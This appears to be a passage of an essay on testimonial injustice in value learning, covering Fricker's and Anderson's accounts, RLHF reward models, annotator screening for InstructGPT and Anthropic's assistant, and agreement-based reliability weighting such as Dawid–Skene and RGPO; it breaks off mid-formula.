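# Testimonial injustice in how value learners weight people's self-reports

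## Credibility, testimonial injustice and learning values from what people say

Testimonial injustice is the wrong a hearer does to a speaker by giving her word too little weight because of a prejudice about her social identity. The philosopher Miranda Fricker developed the idea with human hearers in mind, such as jurors, police officers, colleagues and relatives. Many AI systems are now in a comparable position. These systems, called value learners, infer what people want from ratings, choices and written statements that developers collect from large numbers of people, and then act on the result or train on it.

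The people whose answers go into a value learner disagree with one another, and some answer carelessly, so the learner needs a rule for how much weight to give each answer. Developers can set the weights explicitly by assigning a number to each person. If they don't, a default applies, such as weighting every answer equally.

Here, a self-report is anything a person says or marks about her own values or preferences, such as the sentence "I prefer blunt answers", or a click on one of two AI answers when the click expresses what she prefers. Credibility is how much weight a hearer, human or machine, gives a report when drawing a conclusion. Some people report badly, and it is reasonable to discount what they say. It is difficult to tell when giving someone low credibility wrongs her, and when it is a fair estimate or an honest mistake.

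### Fricker's account

The first chapter of Fricker's *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), titled *Testimonial Injustice*, begins with a scene from the film *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered Dickie Greenleaf, whom she was about to marry. Dickie's father dismisses her suspicion by contrasting female intuition with facts. He may mean it kindly, but he still silences her, and he can do so because they live in a society that sees women as intuitive and not very rational. Fricker calls this identity power, which depends on shared ideas about what it is to be, for example, a woman, a gentleman or a foreigner. It can work even if neither person believes those ideas.

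Hearers have to judge strangers quickly, and Fricker accepts that they can properly use stereotypes as shortcuts. But when a stereotype embodies a prejudice, the hearer gives the speaker more credibility than she should have (a credibility excess) or less (a credibility deficit). An accent can be enough to shift the judgement. The shift is usually small, and prejudice rarely makes anyone reject a plainly believable statement, but it can lower the speaker's credibility just enough that the hearer doesn't believe her and misses something true.

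Fricker argues that a hearer should match the credibility they give a speaker to the evidence that the speaker is offering the truth. Because this is a standard of accuracy, it does not require equal credibility for everyone. A witness with a poor memory can receive little credibility without suffering a credibility deficit.

Fricker's main example comes from Harper Lee's novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*. In Alabama in 1935, Tom Robinson, a young black man, stands trial for raping a white girl, Mayella Ewell. His lawyer, Atticus Finch, proves that whoever beat her led with the left fist, and Robinson has not had proper use of his left arm since a machinery accident in boyhood. The prosecutor asks Robinson why he used to do odd jobs for Mayella without pay, and he answers honestly that he felt sorry for her. The white jurors think a black man has no business pitying a white woman, so his answer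 destroys what little trust they had in him, and they convict him. Fricker insists that the jurors sincerely think he is guilty. Their failure is that they do not believe a man whom the evidence supports.

She draws her definition from this case. Testimonial injustice in its central form occurs if and only if a hearer gives a speaker too little credibility because of identity prejudice, meaning prejudice against people of the speaker's social group.

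A credibility deficit that isn't caused by prejudice does not count as testimonial injustice for Fricker. In her example, a philosopher who specialises in ethics meets an academic whose university website lists him under medical sciences. She takes him for a medic, so when he criticises a theory in her field, she gives his opinion less credit than she would give a fellow ethicist's. He is in fact a medical ethicist. Fricker calls this an innocent error and holds that it does him no testimonial injustice. Fricker says the same of a version in which the philosopher searched the web carelessly, because this makes her a bad inquirer but nothing in her judgement is ethically bad. Fricker adds that the point is largely terminological, and that anyone who disagrees may speak of a weak form of testimonial injustice.

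In the website case, the philosopher followed the evidence she had and it misled her, yet Fricker still describes the man as being in credibility deficit. It therefore makes sense to measure a deficit against how reliable the speaker actually is. A hearer with poor evidence can then give a speaker too little credibility without being at fault, and people who build value learners are often in this position.

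Fricker also separates systematic cases from incidental ones. Suppose the referees of a science journal hold a dogmatic prejudice against a certain research method, and so believe too little of what its users write. These researchers suffer a testimonial injustice, but Fricker classes it as incidental because the prejudice does not disadvantage them elsewhere, such as in court, at the bank or when voting. Tom Robinson's case is systematic because racial prejudice affects him in work, law, education and politics. Even prejudice about an identity can be incidental. Fricker reports a conference at which the research scientists disdained the philosophers of science as a group, a stigma with little force outside the building. Persistence is a separate matter of how often the wrong recurs over time, and an incidental injustice can still ruin a life if it recurs often enough.

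Watson (2025), in the law-journal note *Testimonial Injustice*, quotes Fricker's definition of prejudice. The hearer relies on a widely held, disparaging association between a social group and some attribute, and the association shows "resistance to counter-evidence owing to an ethically bad affective investment". The last part is hard to apply to machines, because a statistical model has no feelings invested in anything. For Fricker's definition to apply unchanged to a value learner, the prejudice has to come from people: the developers who wrote the instructions, the annotators (people who supply ratings or comparisons for training) whose judgements serve as the standard, or the society that produced the data.

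*Toward an Ethics of AI Belief* (Ma and Valton, 2023) offers one answer to the doubt that a machine can judge anyone's credibility at all. It treats a belief as whatever plays the role of one, chiefly by disposing a system to reason and act as though some proposition were true. On that view, a risk score is a belief about a person, or close enough to one for moral purposes. The paper's test case is COMPAS, an algorithm that scores the risk of reoffending. COMPAS gave a score of 8 to Brisha Borden, a black woman with four juvenile misdemeanours, and a score of 3 to Vernon Prater, a white man with two armed robberies and an attempted one. One co-author thinks the score by itself wronged Borden, while the other does not share that intuition if nobody ever learns of the score or acts on it. This disagreement matters little for value learners, because a learner's estimate of someone's reliability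 directly affects what the system concludes.

Fricker thinks the harm of testimonial injustice goes beyond bad outcomes. Watson summarises it as a wrong to the speaker in her capacity as a knower, a capacity essential to human value. *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Tech* (2022) applies this idea to data-science technologies, with examples from criminal justice, workplaces and schools. It argues that such harms matter morally even when they lead to no other harm, though it grants that not all of them are unjust. The point is especially relevant to self-reports, because a speaker is usually the best-placed witness to what she wants, whereas on most other subjects she is one witness among several.

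Fricker denies that credibility is a good to be divided among people, like land or money, because believing one person leaves no less credibility for the next. This part of her account fits value learners badly. Watson reports Jennifer Lackey's objection that credibility is relational. Lackey's example is a group of male scientists who consider their female colleagues reliable but consider themselves more reliable still, and so never accept what the women tell them. Whether or not Lackey is right about conversation, her view better describes a system that draws a single set of conclusions from everyone's answers. In such a system, giving one person more influence leaves less for the rest, and an unearned excess for some can do the same damage as a deficit for others.

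### When the hearer is an institution

Fricker (2007) places the fault in the hearer's judgement and recommends that hearers cultivate the virtue of correcting for their prejudices. Anderson (2012), in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, grants that individual virtue is important and asks what justice would require of whole systems for gathering and assessing testimony. On her view, an institution can commit testimonial injustice through its procedures even when no official does anything blameworthy.

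Christman (2012), in *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson, “Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions”*, explains the difference between transactional and structural injustice. A transactional injustice happens in a particular exchange between people, while a structural injustice appears across a society or institution as the result of many exchanges. Anderson names three ways whole groups can end up with too little credibility even though the individuals involved behave innocently.

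One source of testimonial injustice that Anderson describes is unequal access to the markers of credibility. A city office might take well-drafted written complaints more seriously than others. Every clerk may apply the rule evenly, and good drafting may be a fair sign of care, but people who had poor schooling are still disadvantaged because of an earlier injustice that the office did not commit. A second source is ethnocentrism, in the mild sense of favouring one's own group. It can serve useful social purposes but becomes damaging when segregation magnifies it. The third is what she calls the shared reality bias, in which people who often deal with each other tend to come to see things alike and then find outsiders' views harder to believe.

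Anderson argues that in all three cases, telling individuals to be more virtuous is misplaced or ineffective, because they may be unable to see the pattern they contribute to. She proposes changing the structure instead. *Resisting Epistemic Injustices* describes her diagnosis as segregation along the lines of existing inequalities and her cure as integration. Christman agrees with most of this but warns that structural measures fail when the people who must carry them out do not accept the values behind them. His example is white resistance to affirmative action in the United States.

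Fricker has since moved some way towards Anderson. In her abstract in the programme of the University of Bristol's *Understanding Epistemic Injustice* conference, she credits Anderson with widening testimonial injustice from something purely transactional to include a structural kind. Watson describes Fricker's later proposal that institutions can have vices of their own, either in their processes, such as habitually viewing evidence with prejudice, or in their ethos, such as caring too little about the truth. *Silence and Institutional Prejudice* argues that citizens are not free unless they get a fair hearing when they contest wrongful treatment, so police forces, juries and complaints panels need the virtue of testimonial justice too.

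Anderson's argument is relevant to value learners because they are much more like the complaints office than like Marge's would-be father-in-law. They process reports in bulk, by rule, and the people who wrote the rule may never read one. Philosophers still disagree about whether a procedure can be unjust when there is no prejudice anywhere behind it, but since Anderson's argument, the absence of a bigoted hearer is no longer enough to rule out injustice.

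### From comparisons to a trained model

The most widely used procedure for learning preferences goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, survey it from a statistician's point of view. Developers begin with a language model that has already learned to produce text, and train it further on good answers written by people. They then carry out the steps in which human preferences do their work:

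1. Annotators see a question with two possible answers and mark the one they prefer. Comparing two answers is often much easier than writing an ideal one.
2. The developers fit a reward model to these comparisons. A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a single number, which is higher for answers that people are more likely to prefer.
3. The developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores, usually with a penalty that keeps it from drifting too far from where it began.

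The annotators take no part after the second step. The language model trains on the scores, and if the fitting procedure gave someone's comparisons little influence, no later step restores it.

Liu and colleagues give an example of a comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on many language models. Asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered Jacob Zuma. The other named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the annotator preferred that answer. An annotator who chose Zuma would have made a mistake. If the two answers had differed only in bluntness, an annotator who made the opposite choice might have wanted something different. The dataset would record both comparisons in the same form, as a preferred answer and a rejected one.

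To turn such marks into scores, statisticians need an assumption about how scores produce choices. The usual one is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. With a term added for the individual annotator it reads:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(β(r(y₁) − r(y₂)))

Here y₁ and y₂ are the two answers, and r(y₁) and r(y₂) are their scores, or rewards, which represent how much the person values each. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. It equals one half when z is zero, approaches 1 as z grows, and approaches 0 as z falls. The reliability parameter β measures how closely the person's choices follow the values that the learner attributes to her. If the two scores differ by 1, a person with β = 3 picks the higher-scoring answer about 95% of the time, a person with β = 1 about 73% of the time, and a person with β = 0 half of the time.

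Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the annotators' choices most probable, and β acts as credibility in this process. If a developer gives someone a β of zero, her choices are equally probable whatever the scores are, so they cannot shift the scores even if she answers every question. A larger β makes a choice that contradicts the current scores less probable under those scores, so the fit has to change them more to accommodate it.

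The simplest systems leave β out, which amounts to giving everyone the same β. Liu and colleagues point out that this version assumes a single preference mechanism common to all annotators, although real annotators differ in expertise, attention, consistency and values. Giving each annotator their own β relaxes this assumption only in part, because the formula above still uses the same r for everyone. The model therefore keeps the shared-values assumption that all annotators report on one common set of values, so it must treat disagreement as error. It can represent someone who wants different things only as a person with a low β.

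Liu and colleagues describe other models, including ones in which reliability varies with the kind of question and personalised ones that give individuals or subgroups their own scores. They regard the developer's choice of what to estimate as the central difficulty. The options are an average of people's values, the values of a subgroup, those of each person, or some compromise that holds up across all of them. Direct preference optimisation, which skips the reward model, does not avoid this difficulty, because it trains the language model directly on the comparisons using the same kind of choice formula.

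### Why unusual values can look like unreliable reporting

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of data on behaviour alone can settle whether a person has unusual values or reports ordinary ones badly.

They describe a person by two hidden things. One is a reward function R, which measures how good each action is for her in each situation. The other is a planner p, which turns the reward function into behaviour and contains all her rationality, biases and slips. An observer sees only her policy π, which is what she does in every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if p(R) = π. The learner must infer the right pair from π.

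Every reward function is compatible with every policy. For any reward function R and policy π, let p be a planner that produces π no matter what reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π, so nothing the person does can count against R. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so watching for longer would not help. The observer also has no safe course of action, because whatever it does, there is some reward function it cannot rule out under which the person loses at least half as much as in the worst possible case.

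Preferring simpler explanations does not reliably exclude such seemingly absurd planners, according to Armstrong and Mindermann, who measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program. Some of the simplest compatible pairs are useless, such as a person who values nothing and just happens to behave this way, or one who values exactly each action she takes and is therefore perfectly rational. If p and R give a reasonable account of somebody, the same behaviour is also predicted by an about equally simple account in which she wants the opposite of everything and plans perversely. Similarly, reversing the signs of both β and r in the choice formula leaves every probability unchanged. This argument is less airtight than the first, because simplicity depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann concede that one could contrive a language in which the claim is false,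 and they offer it as a semi-formal result about reasonable languages.

They conclude that a learner needs a normative assumption, which is an assumption about the person's values or planning that the learner cannot get from observation. People evidently share such assumptions, since they often agree about when somebody is acting irrationally.

In practice, it helps a value learner a good deal to ask people what they want as well as watch them. But an answer is also a piece of behaviour, and it is evidence about someone's values only if the learner assumes that the person understood the question, knows her own mind and is mostly sincere. Some philosophers of testimony hold that hearers are entitled to assume this unless they have reason to doubt it. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, it is an assumption about the planner, and it plays the role that credibility plays in Fricker's account.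 A value learner has to make some assumption of this kind, but the mathematics does not require it to make the same one for everybody.

An annotator who always picks the shorter of two answers may like brevity, or she may prefer thorough answers but be too tired to read them. Her choices are the same either way. A developer who thinks she is conscientious will probably settle on the first explanation, and one who thinks she is clicking through for the money will settle on the second.

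### Ten people and a hundred comparisons

A small invented example can quantify this. Ten people each work through the same 100 comparisons between two AI answers. Seven belong to group A and three to group B. The groups could differ in region, religion, age or anything else. Everyone within a group has the same preferences. The two groups prefer the same answer in 60 of the comparisons and different answers in the other 40.

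All ten are equally good at reporting, and each marks the answer she really prefers 90% of the time. In the choice formula, this means β(r(y₁) − r(y₂)) is about 2.2, where r stands for the person's own values, y₁ for the answer she prefers and y₂ for the other answer.

Now suppose that somebody compares the marks with what group A prefers. A member of group A matches on 90 comparisons out of 100, on average. A member of group B matches on 54 of the 60 shared ones. On the other 40 she matches only when she slips and marks the answer she does not want, which happens 4 times. That makes 58 in all:

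0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58

Two explanations fit the figure of 58%. Group B may want what group A wants but report it only slightly more accurately than a coin toss would. Or they may report as well as anyone but want something different on 40 of the comparisons. The matches would be distributed differently across the comparisons under each explanation.

| Explanation of group B's marks | Matches on the 60 comparisons | Matches on the other 40 | Matches on all 100 |
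|---|---|---|---|
| Noise: same values as group A, 58% correct reporting | 58% | 58% | 58% |
| Different values: opposite preferences on 40, 90% correct reporting | 90% | 10% | 58% |

A learner that records only the total cannot distinguish these rows. One that examines each comparison separately can rule out random noise that favors neither option, if its model allows for a second set of values. If it assumes that both groups share the same values, it can still attribute the 40 reversals to a consistent bias in group B, and by Armstrong and Mindermann's result, no number of further choices would prove it wrong.

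In the example, group B is by construction exactly as reliable as group A. A learner that attributes group B's disagreement to noise therefore places its three members in credibility deficit, which disadvantages them on the 40 comparisons where they want something the majority does not.

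## Selecting annotators by agreement with the developer

A developer decides whose answers to collect before any learner weighs them. A rejected applicant has no influence on the reward model, just like an annotator with a β of zero. Developers have often rejected applicants because their test answers differed from the developer's own. Whether this wrongs anyone depends on what the developer is hiring annotators to do, which developers have rarely made clear.

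### OpenAI's screening test for InstructGPT

OpenAI used RLHF to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, report that they hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. They wanted people who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting harmful outputs, so they assessed candidates on four tasks:

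- **Flagging sensitive text.** The researchers marked which texts in a set could provoke strong negative feelings, for example because they were toxic, sexual or political. They then measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
- **Ranking answers.** Candidates ranked several model answers to the same request, and the researchers compared these rankings with their own.
- **Writing answers to sensitive requests.** The researchers scored each answer from 1 to 7.
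- **Self-assessment.** Candidates named the topics or cultural groups for which they felt able to identify sensitive speech. OpenAI could not legally hire by demographic group, and it hoped this question would help it assemble a team with broad coverage.

The cut-offs were 75% agreement on flagging and on rankings, and an average of 6 out of 7 for writing. They were soft, and the researchers made the final choice subjectively from anonymised records. Still, 75% is demanding. Ouyang and colleagues mention an earlier project on summarising text in which researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The tasks differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that candidates had to agree with the researchers about as often as researchers agree with one another.

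Nineteen of the contractors answered a voluntary survey. About half described themselves as Southeast Asian and about a third as white. Filipinos and Bangladeshis each made up 22%, and Americans 17%. About three quarters were under 35, and nearly 90% had an undergraduate or master's degree. So the pool was not mostly American, even though candidates had to pass a test of agreement with researchers at an American company. But the appendix gives no figures for the candidates who failed, so outsiders cannot tell whether the test removed some groups more than others.

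OpenAI also hired a second set of labellers from the same suppliers without giving them the screening test. These labellers agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened labellers, and they preferred InstructGPT to its predecessor about as often. This is evidence against the idea that unscreened labellers would have produced mostly noise. It doesn't prove that screening was useless, because people can agree with each other while all being careless in the same way.

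### Anthropic's selection by writing

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes a different policy at Anthropic, where the researchers did not filter workers by agreement and largely let them decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Workers chatted with a model and at each turn chose the more helpful and honest of two responses. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the more harmful response.

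The researchers instead selected people by their writing, suspecting that those who write well and hold interesting conversations also judge responses well. They began with experienced US workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. From the roughly 20 most prolific, who had produced about 80% of the data, they kept those whose conversations were sophisticated and varied. They vetted workers on Upwork in a similar way and banned a few people whose data was very poor.

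The researchers later compared their own choices with the workers' on about 320 examples and found that they agreed only about 63% of the time. A typical worker in this pool would have failed OpenAI's soft cut-off.

Bai and colleagues found the usual quality checks unsuitable for their project. When they had workers review one another's conversations, those who often raised difficult topics got lower agreement scores because choosing between the responses was harder. Filtering on those scores would have removed workers for raising difficult topics.

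Selecting annotators by their writing carries the same risk as in Anderson's example of the city office that favours well-drafted complaints. Among workers who answered Anthropic's survey, 35% of the 115 general workers had no college degree, compared with 18% of the 28 select workers. The samples are small, and about half of the select workers came from Upwork, so the writing checks may not explain the gap. But good writing depends on schooling, and someone with little schooling can still know which of two answers she prefers.

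Anthropic also tried workers from outside the United States and found their data considerably worse. Bai and colleagues say they based this impression on spot-checks, not a systematic study. If the spot-checks were wrong, a very large group of people lost their influence because of a mistake. Nothing in the paper suggests prejudice, so Fricker would probably treat such a mistake as innocent or careless. Anderson would still ask whether the procedure was fair to the people it excluded.

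### What developers disclose now

Both accounts are several years old, and developers have since published much less about the people who rate their models' answers. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, gives the age, education and ethnicity of Anthropic's 2022 workers. For Claude 3 (2024), it found only a general statement that Anthropic works with several data work platforms, which engage and manage the workers, followed by a list of the workers' tasks. It found a similar statement for Claude 4. Neither statement covers how the platforms choose workers.

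Other developers are no more forthcoming. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores companies out of 100 on how much they disclose, and the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline*, Meta released no technical report for its Llama 4 model. No developer seems to have published anything as detailed as InstructGPT's appendix for a model released in 2025 or 2026, so outsiders cannot tell whether agreement with the developer still decides who gets hired.

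Academic work gives some idea of how common the practice has been. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) lists frequent agreement with experts as a standard criterion by which developers select labellers. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a survey of datasets of rated arguments, finds that consistency with experts is among the main reasons researchers give for choosing their annotators. However, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), an audit of language technology papers from 2018 to 2025, finds that many omit the annotators' backgrounds, their training and how far they agreed. Papers that use annotators to evaluate models report less than papers that use them to build datasets.

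### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers have hired annotators for three different purposes without distinguishing them.

An annotator's role may be to apply the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to decide. If so, she should answer as the designers would, and they have no reason not to overrule her when they disagree.

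Annotators may instead supply evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or about what a community believes or prefers. Designers who ignore good evidence because it contradicts their views are being irrational.

Finally, annotators may have authority, meaning their decision gives the designers a reason to act whether or not it is correct. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature. A lone contractor has no such authority, but a group can acquire it if the group is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to be bound by its decisions.

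Each purpose calls for a different way of choosing annotators, checking their work and handling disagreement:

| Role of annotators | Whom to select | How to check their work | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who answer as the designers would | Compare it with the designers' own labels | As noise |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | See whether annotators agree with each other | Usually as error, which a majority vote can reduce |
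| Evidence about a community's preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Avoid both of these checks | As part of the finding, recorded in percentages |
| Authority | A random or representative sample | Avoid both of these checks | As a dispute to settle fairly, often by majority vote |

*Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate-speech datasets, reports a similar division. Reducing several people's answers to a single correct label makes sense when guidelines prescribe one interpretation, but it defeats the purpose of a dataset meant to record how people's judgements vary.

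Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension, and Ouyang and colleagues support this reading when they say they aligned the model to their own preferences as researchers. He classes Anthropic's project as evidence, because Bai and colleagues appealed to the wisdom of the crowd. Neither project fits its class perfectly. OpenAI's self-assessment question makes little sense if annotators only had to copy the researchers, and Anthropic's researchers discussed hard cases with the workers in a shared chat channel, which mixed the researchers' own views into the evidence.

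Coyne also points out that annotators may not know which role they have. OpenAI told its labellers to make sure outputs were helpful, truthful and harmless. A labeller could judge this by company policy, her community's standards or her own opinion, and the data may mix all three.

### When screening is a judgement of credibility

Suppose a developer asks an annotator which of two answers better fits company policy, and corrects her when she picks the blunt one. She was reporting what the company wants, which the company knows better than she does, so the developer has not doubted anything she said about herself. For this job, a test of agreement measures the skill required. An applicant who fails it has suffered no credibility deficit, even if she would have reported her own values faithfully. A recruiter could still wrong her through ordinary prejudice, for instance by assuming from her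 accent that she could not follow the policy.

Now suppose the developer asks the annotator which answer she prefers. She is in the best position to know. If the developer counts her choice as a mistake because the researchers prefer the other answer, and drops her for making too many such mistakes, she suffers a credibility deficit. If prejudice isn't the cause, this may be one of Fricker's innocent errors. For instance, the researchers may never have considered that a careful person might disagree with them.

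The developer's reason for dropping her therefore matters. A developer who drops her because they think her data is bad has judged her credibility. Another might believe her completely but exclude her because they don't want to build a product for people with her tastes.

Ouyang and colleagues mostly asked InstructGPT's labellers to infer what the user who wrote each request wanted, rather than report their own preferences. But for borderline cases in the final evaluation, the researchers told labellers to choose the output they themselves would rather receive from a customer assistant. In these cases, the labellers were giving self-reports.

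OpenAI's flagging test raises a sharper worry, because OpenAI wanted people who knew what would offend different groups. A candidate may recognise a phrase as an insult to her own community when the researchers have labelled it harmless. She then loses a mark for knowing something that they don't. A 75% cut-off leaves room for a few such cases, but the test still counts her knowledge as error on the subject for which OpenAI wanted it. Coyne notes that groups can suffer epistemic injustice when developers exclude them from judgements of this kind.

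### The difference between a disbelieved witness and a lost vote

If annotators have authority, a developer who screens them for agreement commits a different wrong. An election official who throws away a ballot does not usually doubt that the voter wants the candidate she marked, and he may throw it away because he is sure she does. The voter's complaint is that he denied her the right to take part in the decision.

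The two wrongs call for different remedies. If the designer in the ten-person example rejects all three members of group B, and later learns exactly what they want from a reliable survey and believes it, the designer has corrected the credibility deficit. But if the ten were supposed to decide together how the system behaves, the three have still lost their say, even if the designer takes their wishes into account. The designer might instead let all ten vote and adopt group A's answers on the 40 disputed comparisons by seven votes to three. Group B may then have a complaint about majority rule, even though the designer believed everything they reported.

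A hearer may be right to give an unreliable witness half the usual weight, but giving a citizen half a vote because she fills in forms carelessly is much harder to defend. Both appear as a lower β in the choice formula, so a reader cannot tell from β alone which of the two the developer has done.

On Coyne's account, only a representative group can have authority, so rejecting a freelancer who fails an ordinary hiring test does not deprive her of a say. The wrong arises when a developer removes annotators who disagree with it and then presents the rest as speaking for the public. The removed annotators lose their say, and so do the people they would have represented. Coyne adds that such a developer may appear to pass responsibility for the system's behaviour to the public while keeping most of the control. OpenAI avoided this in the InstructGPT paper, where Ouyang and colleagues say that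 they do not claim their labellers are the right source of preferences.

### A 75% cut-off in the ten-person example

A designer who shares group A's values screens the ten people by checking how often they prefer the same answers as the designer. The test has 50 comparisons, drawn at random from a large pool in which the groups disagree on 40%. A person needs at least 38 matches to reach 75%.

Each member of group A matches the designer 90% of the time and has about a 99.9% chance of passing. Each member of group B matches 58% of the time, or 29 matches on average, and has about a 0.6% chance of passing. The chance that all three members of group B fail is about 98%, although they report their own values as accurately as anyone in group A.

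The result depends heavily on how many of the comparisons are disputed:

| Share of disputed comparisons | Group B's average match with the designer | Chance that a member of group B passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 82% | 90% |
| 20% | 74% | 45% |
| 40% | 58% | 0.6% |

Disputes over values probably arose in much less than 40% of the annotators' ordinary work on InstructGPT, since only about 7% of the requests used to train its reward model had sensitive content. But OpenAI built the flagging test around sensitive material, so people with unusual values probably had more chances to disagree with the researchers during screening than on the job.

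Screening also removes the evidence that anyone disagrees. Without screening, about 66% of the marks on the disputed comparisons favour group A's answer (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1). The other 34% favour group B's answer, so an analyst could discover that there are two sets of preferences. After screening, 90% of the marks favour group A's answer and the rest are group A's own mistakes, so no later analysis of this data can recover what group B wanted.

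Bai and colleagues say agreement checks are usually meant to get labellers to match the researchers' answers more closely. A member of group B who needs the job can pass such a check by guessing what the designer would choose. She then stays in the pool, but her answers no longer report her own values.

### How much of the case for screening requires shared values

Developers have good reasons to screen annotators. Some click at random to get paid, some do not read the language well, and some ignore the instructions. Bai and colleagues found that their workers often preferred responses containing web addresses that did not work, although the instructions warned that the model invents them. Part of the disagreement between the workers and the researchers therefore came from the workers' mistakes, and a model trained on such choices can learn to make things up.

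A developer can catch these faults without testing anyone's values. If the groups agree on all 50 test comparisons, members of both groups have a 99.9% chance of passing, while someone who clicks at random passes about once in 6,500 attempts. In practice, the developer could use comparisons with a checkable answer, such as one where a response gets a fact wrong or ignores a clear instruction. A separate test can measure language skill directly.

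It is hard to know which comparisons are safe to use, because the right answer may seem equally obvious in all of them to a designer who shares group A's values. The designer can find the disputed ones only by asking members of group B, and must ask before a test screens those members out.

Some annotation work does require agreement with the developer. A company that wants its assistant to refuse certain requests needs annotators who will apply that rule even if they would have chosen a different one. Coyne also thinks companies have a legitimate say over their products' style. He recommends splitting annotation into separate tasks, each with its own annotator selection and instructions, and concedes that this takes more computing power. A developer could then select for agreement on tasks where annotators apply company policy, and test only for care and comprehension on tasks where they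 report their own preferences.

For *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), researchers hired 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India and told them to follow their own opinion rather than an external rubric. According to the paper, developers often use such a rubric when they collect "preferences".

It is unclear how much developers would lose by giving up agreement tests for this kind of work. Anthropic trained a useful assistant without one, and OpenAI's unscreened labellers agreed with each other more often than its screened ones did. But neither finding compares models trained on answers from people who passed such a test with models trained on answers from people who never took it. A developer who gives up the test may also still use agreement later to compute reliability scores from the answers it has collected.

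## Estimating reliability from agreement with other annotators

When several annotators answer the same comparisons, a developer can score each annotator by how often that person agrees with the rest, and give the high scorers more weight. This requires no answer key or screening test. But statisticians devised the approach for questions with a right answer. If annotators are reporting what they want, a careful person with unusual preferences gets a low score.

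### The Dawid–Skene method

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, started from patient records. Observers make mistakes when they record details about a patient, and often nobody has the true answer to check them against. Dawid and Skene showed how to estimate each observer's error rate anyway, by going round a loop:

1. Guess the true answer to each question, for instance by taking a majority vote.
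2. Score each annotator as though the guesses were true. Her scores form a confusion matrix, a table that gives, for each true answer, how often she chooses each of the possible answers.
3. Guess the true answers again, now giving more weight to annotators with better scores.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results stop changing.

In the full version, the guesses are probabilities, so a question can be 80% likely to have one answer and 20% likely to have another.

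The weights in step 3 follow from the rules of probability. Suppose there are two possible answers, and an annotator is equally accurate whichever is true. If she is right 90% of the time, she is nine times as likely to choose the true answer as the false one, so her vote multiplies the odds in favour of her answer by nine. The vote of someone who is right 58% of the time multiplies them by only 1.38. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each annotator gets a weight of

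ln(a / (1 − a))

where a is her accuracy. The weight is 2.20 at 90% accuracy, 0.32 at 58% and zero at 50%.

*Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* describes software for the method and mentions uses in astronomy and bioinformatics. It also states the hope that ratings accurately reflect the items' true characteristics. That hope is reasonable for a diagnosis or an astronomical image, which most trained observers get right more often than not.

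Estimating reliability from agreement works only if most annotators are right. If every inferred answer were swapped for its opposite and every annotator treated as reliably wrong, the data would be exactly as probable as before. Armstrong and Mindermann found the same reversal in inferring a person's values. Starting from a majority vote steers the estimates away from the reversed solution because it assumes that most people are right. When the question is what people want, starting this way means that everyone's accuracy is measured against what the majority wants.

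### How RGPO weights annotators

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply the Dawid–Skene method to language model training in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They call their version Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO). They object that existing methods give a comparison that splits annotators 3–2 as much weight in training as one they agree on 5–0.

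RGPO assumes that each comparison has a "latent true preference", which nobody observes and which reflects the real difference in quality between the two answers. Huang and colleagues say they do not mean to force a single objectively correct answer, and that the true preference is a statistical device for combining conflicting opinions. But the equations contain exactly one true preference per comparison, and the model uses each annotator's distance from it to score her. The paper also lists "cultural background", along with capability and attention, as a reason annotators differ in reliability. The model therefore treats people who want different things because of their culture as if they differed in how well they report.

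An annotator can prefer the first answer, prefer the second or call a tie, so her confusion matrix has three rows and three columns. An annotator who avoids choosing between the answers would have large numbers in the tie column. Once the loop converges, RGPO uses the results in two ways.

It labels each comparison with whichever of the three possible true preferences is most probable given the votes and the confusion matrices. If a tie is most probable, it excludes the comparison from the training data.

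It also decides how strongly to train on each remaining comparison. Here RGPO reduces each annotator's confusion matrix to a single reliability score, q, which is the average of her rates of correct answers across the three possible truths. Among the annotators who did not call a tie, it turns the scores into shares that add up to 1:

wⱼ = qⱼ / (sum of the q scores of everyone who chose a side)

Adding up the shares on each side gives two proportions, P₁ and P₂. A consistency score then measures how lopsided they are:

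s = 1 + P₁ log₂ P₁ + P₂ log₂ P₂

It is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if the two sides have equal shares. Finally, RGPO multiplies the ordinary training loss for the comparison by

½(tanh(s/λ) + 1)

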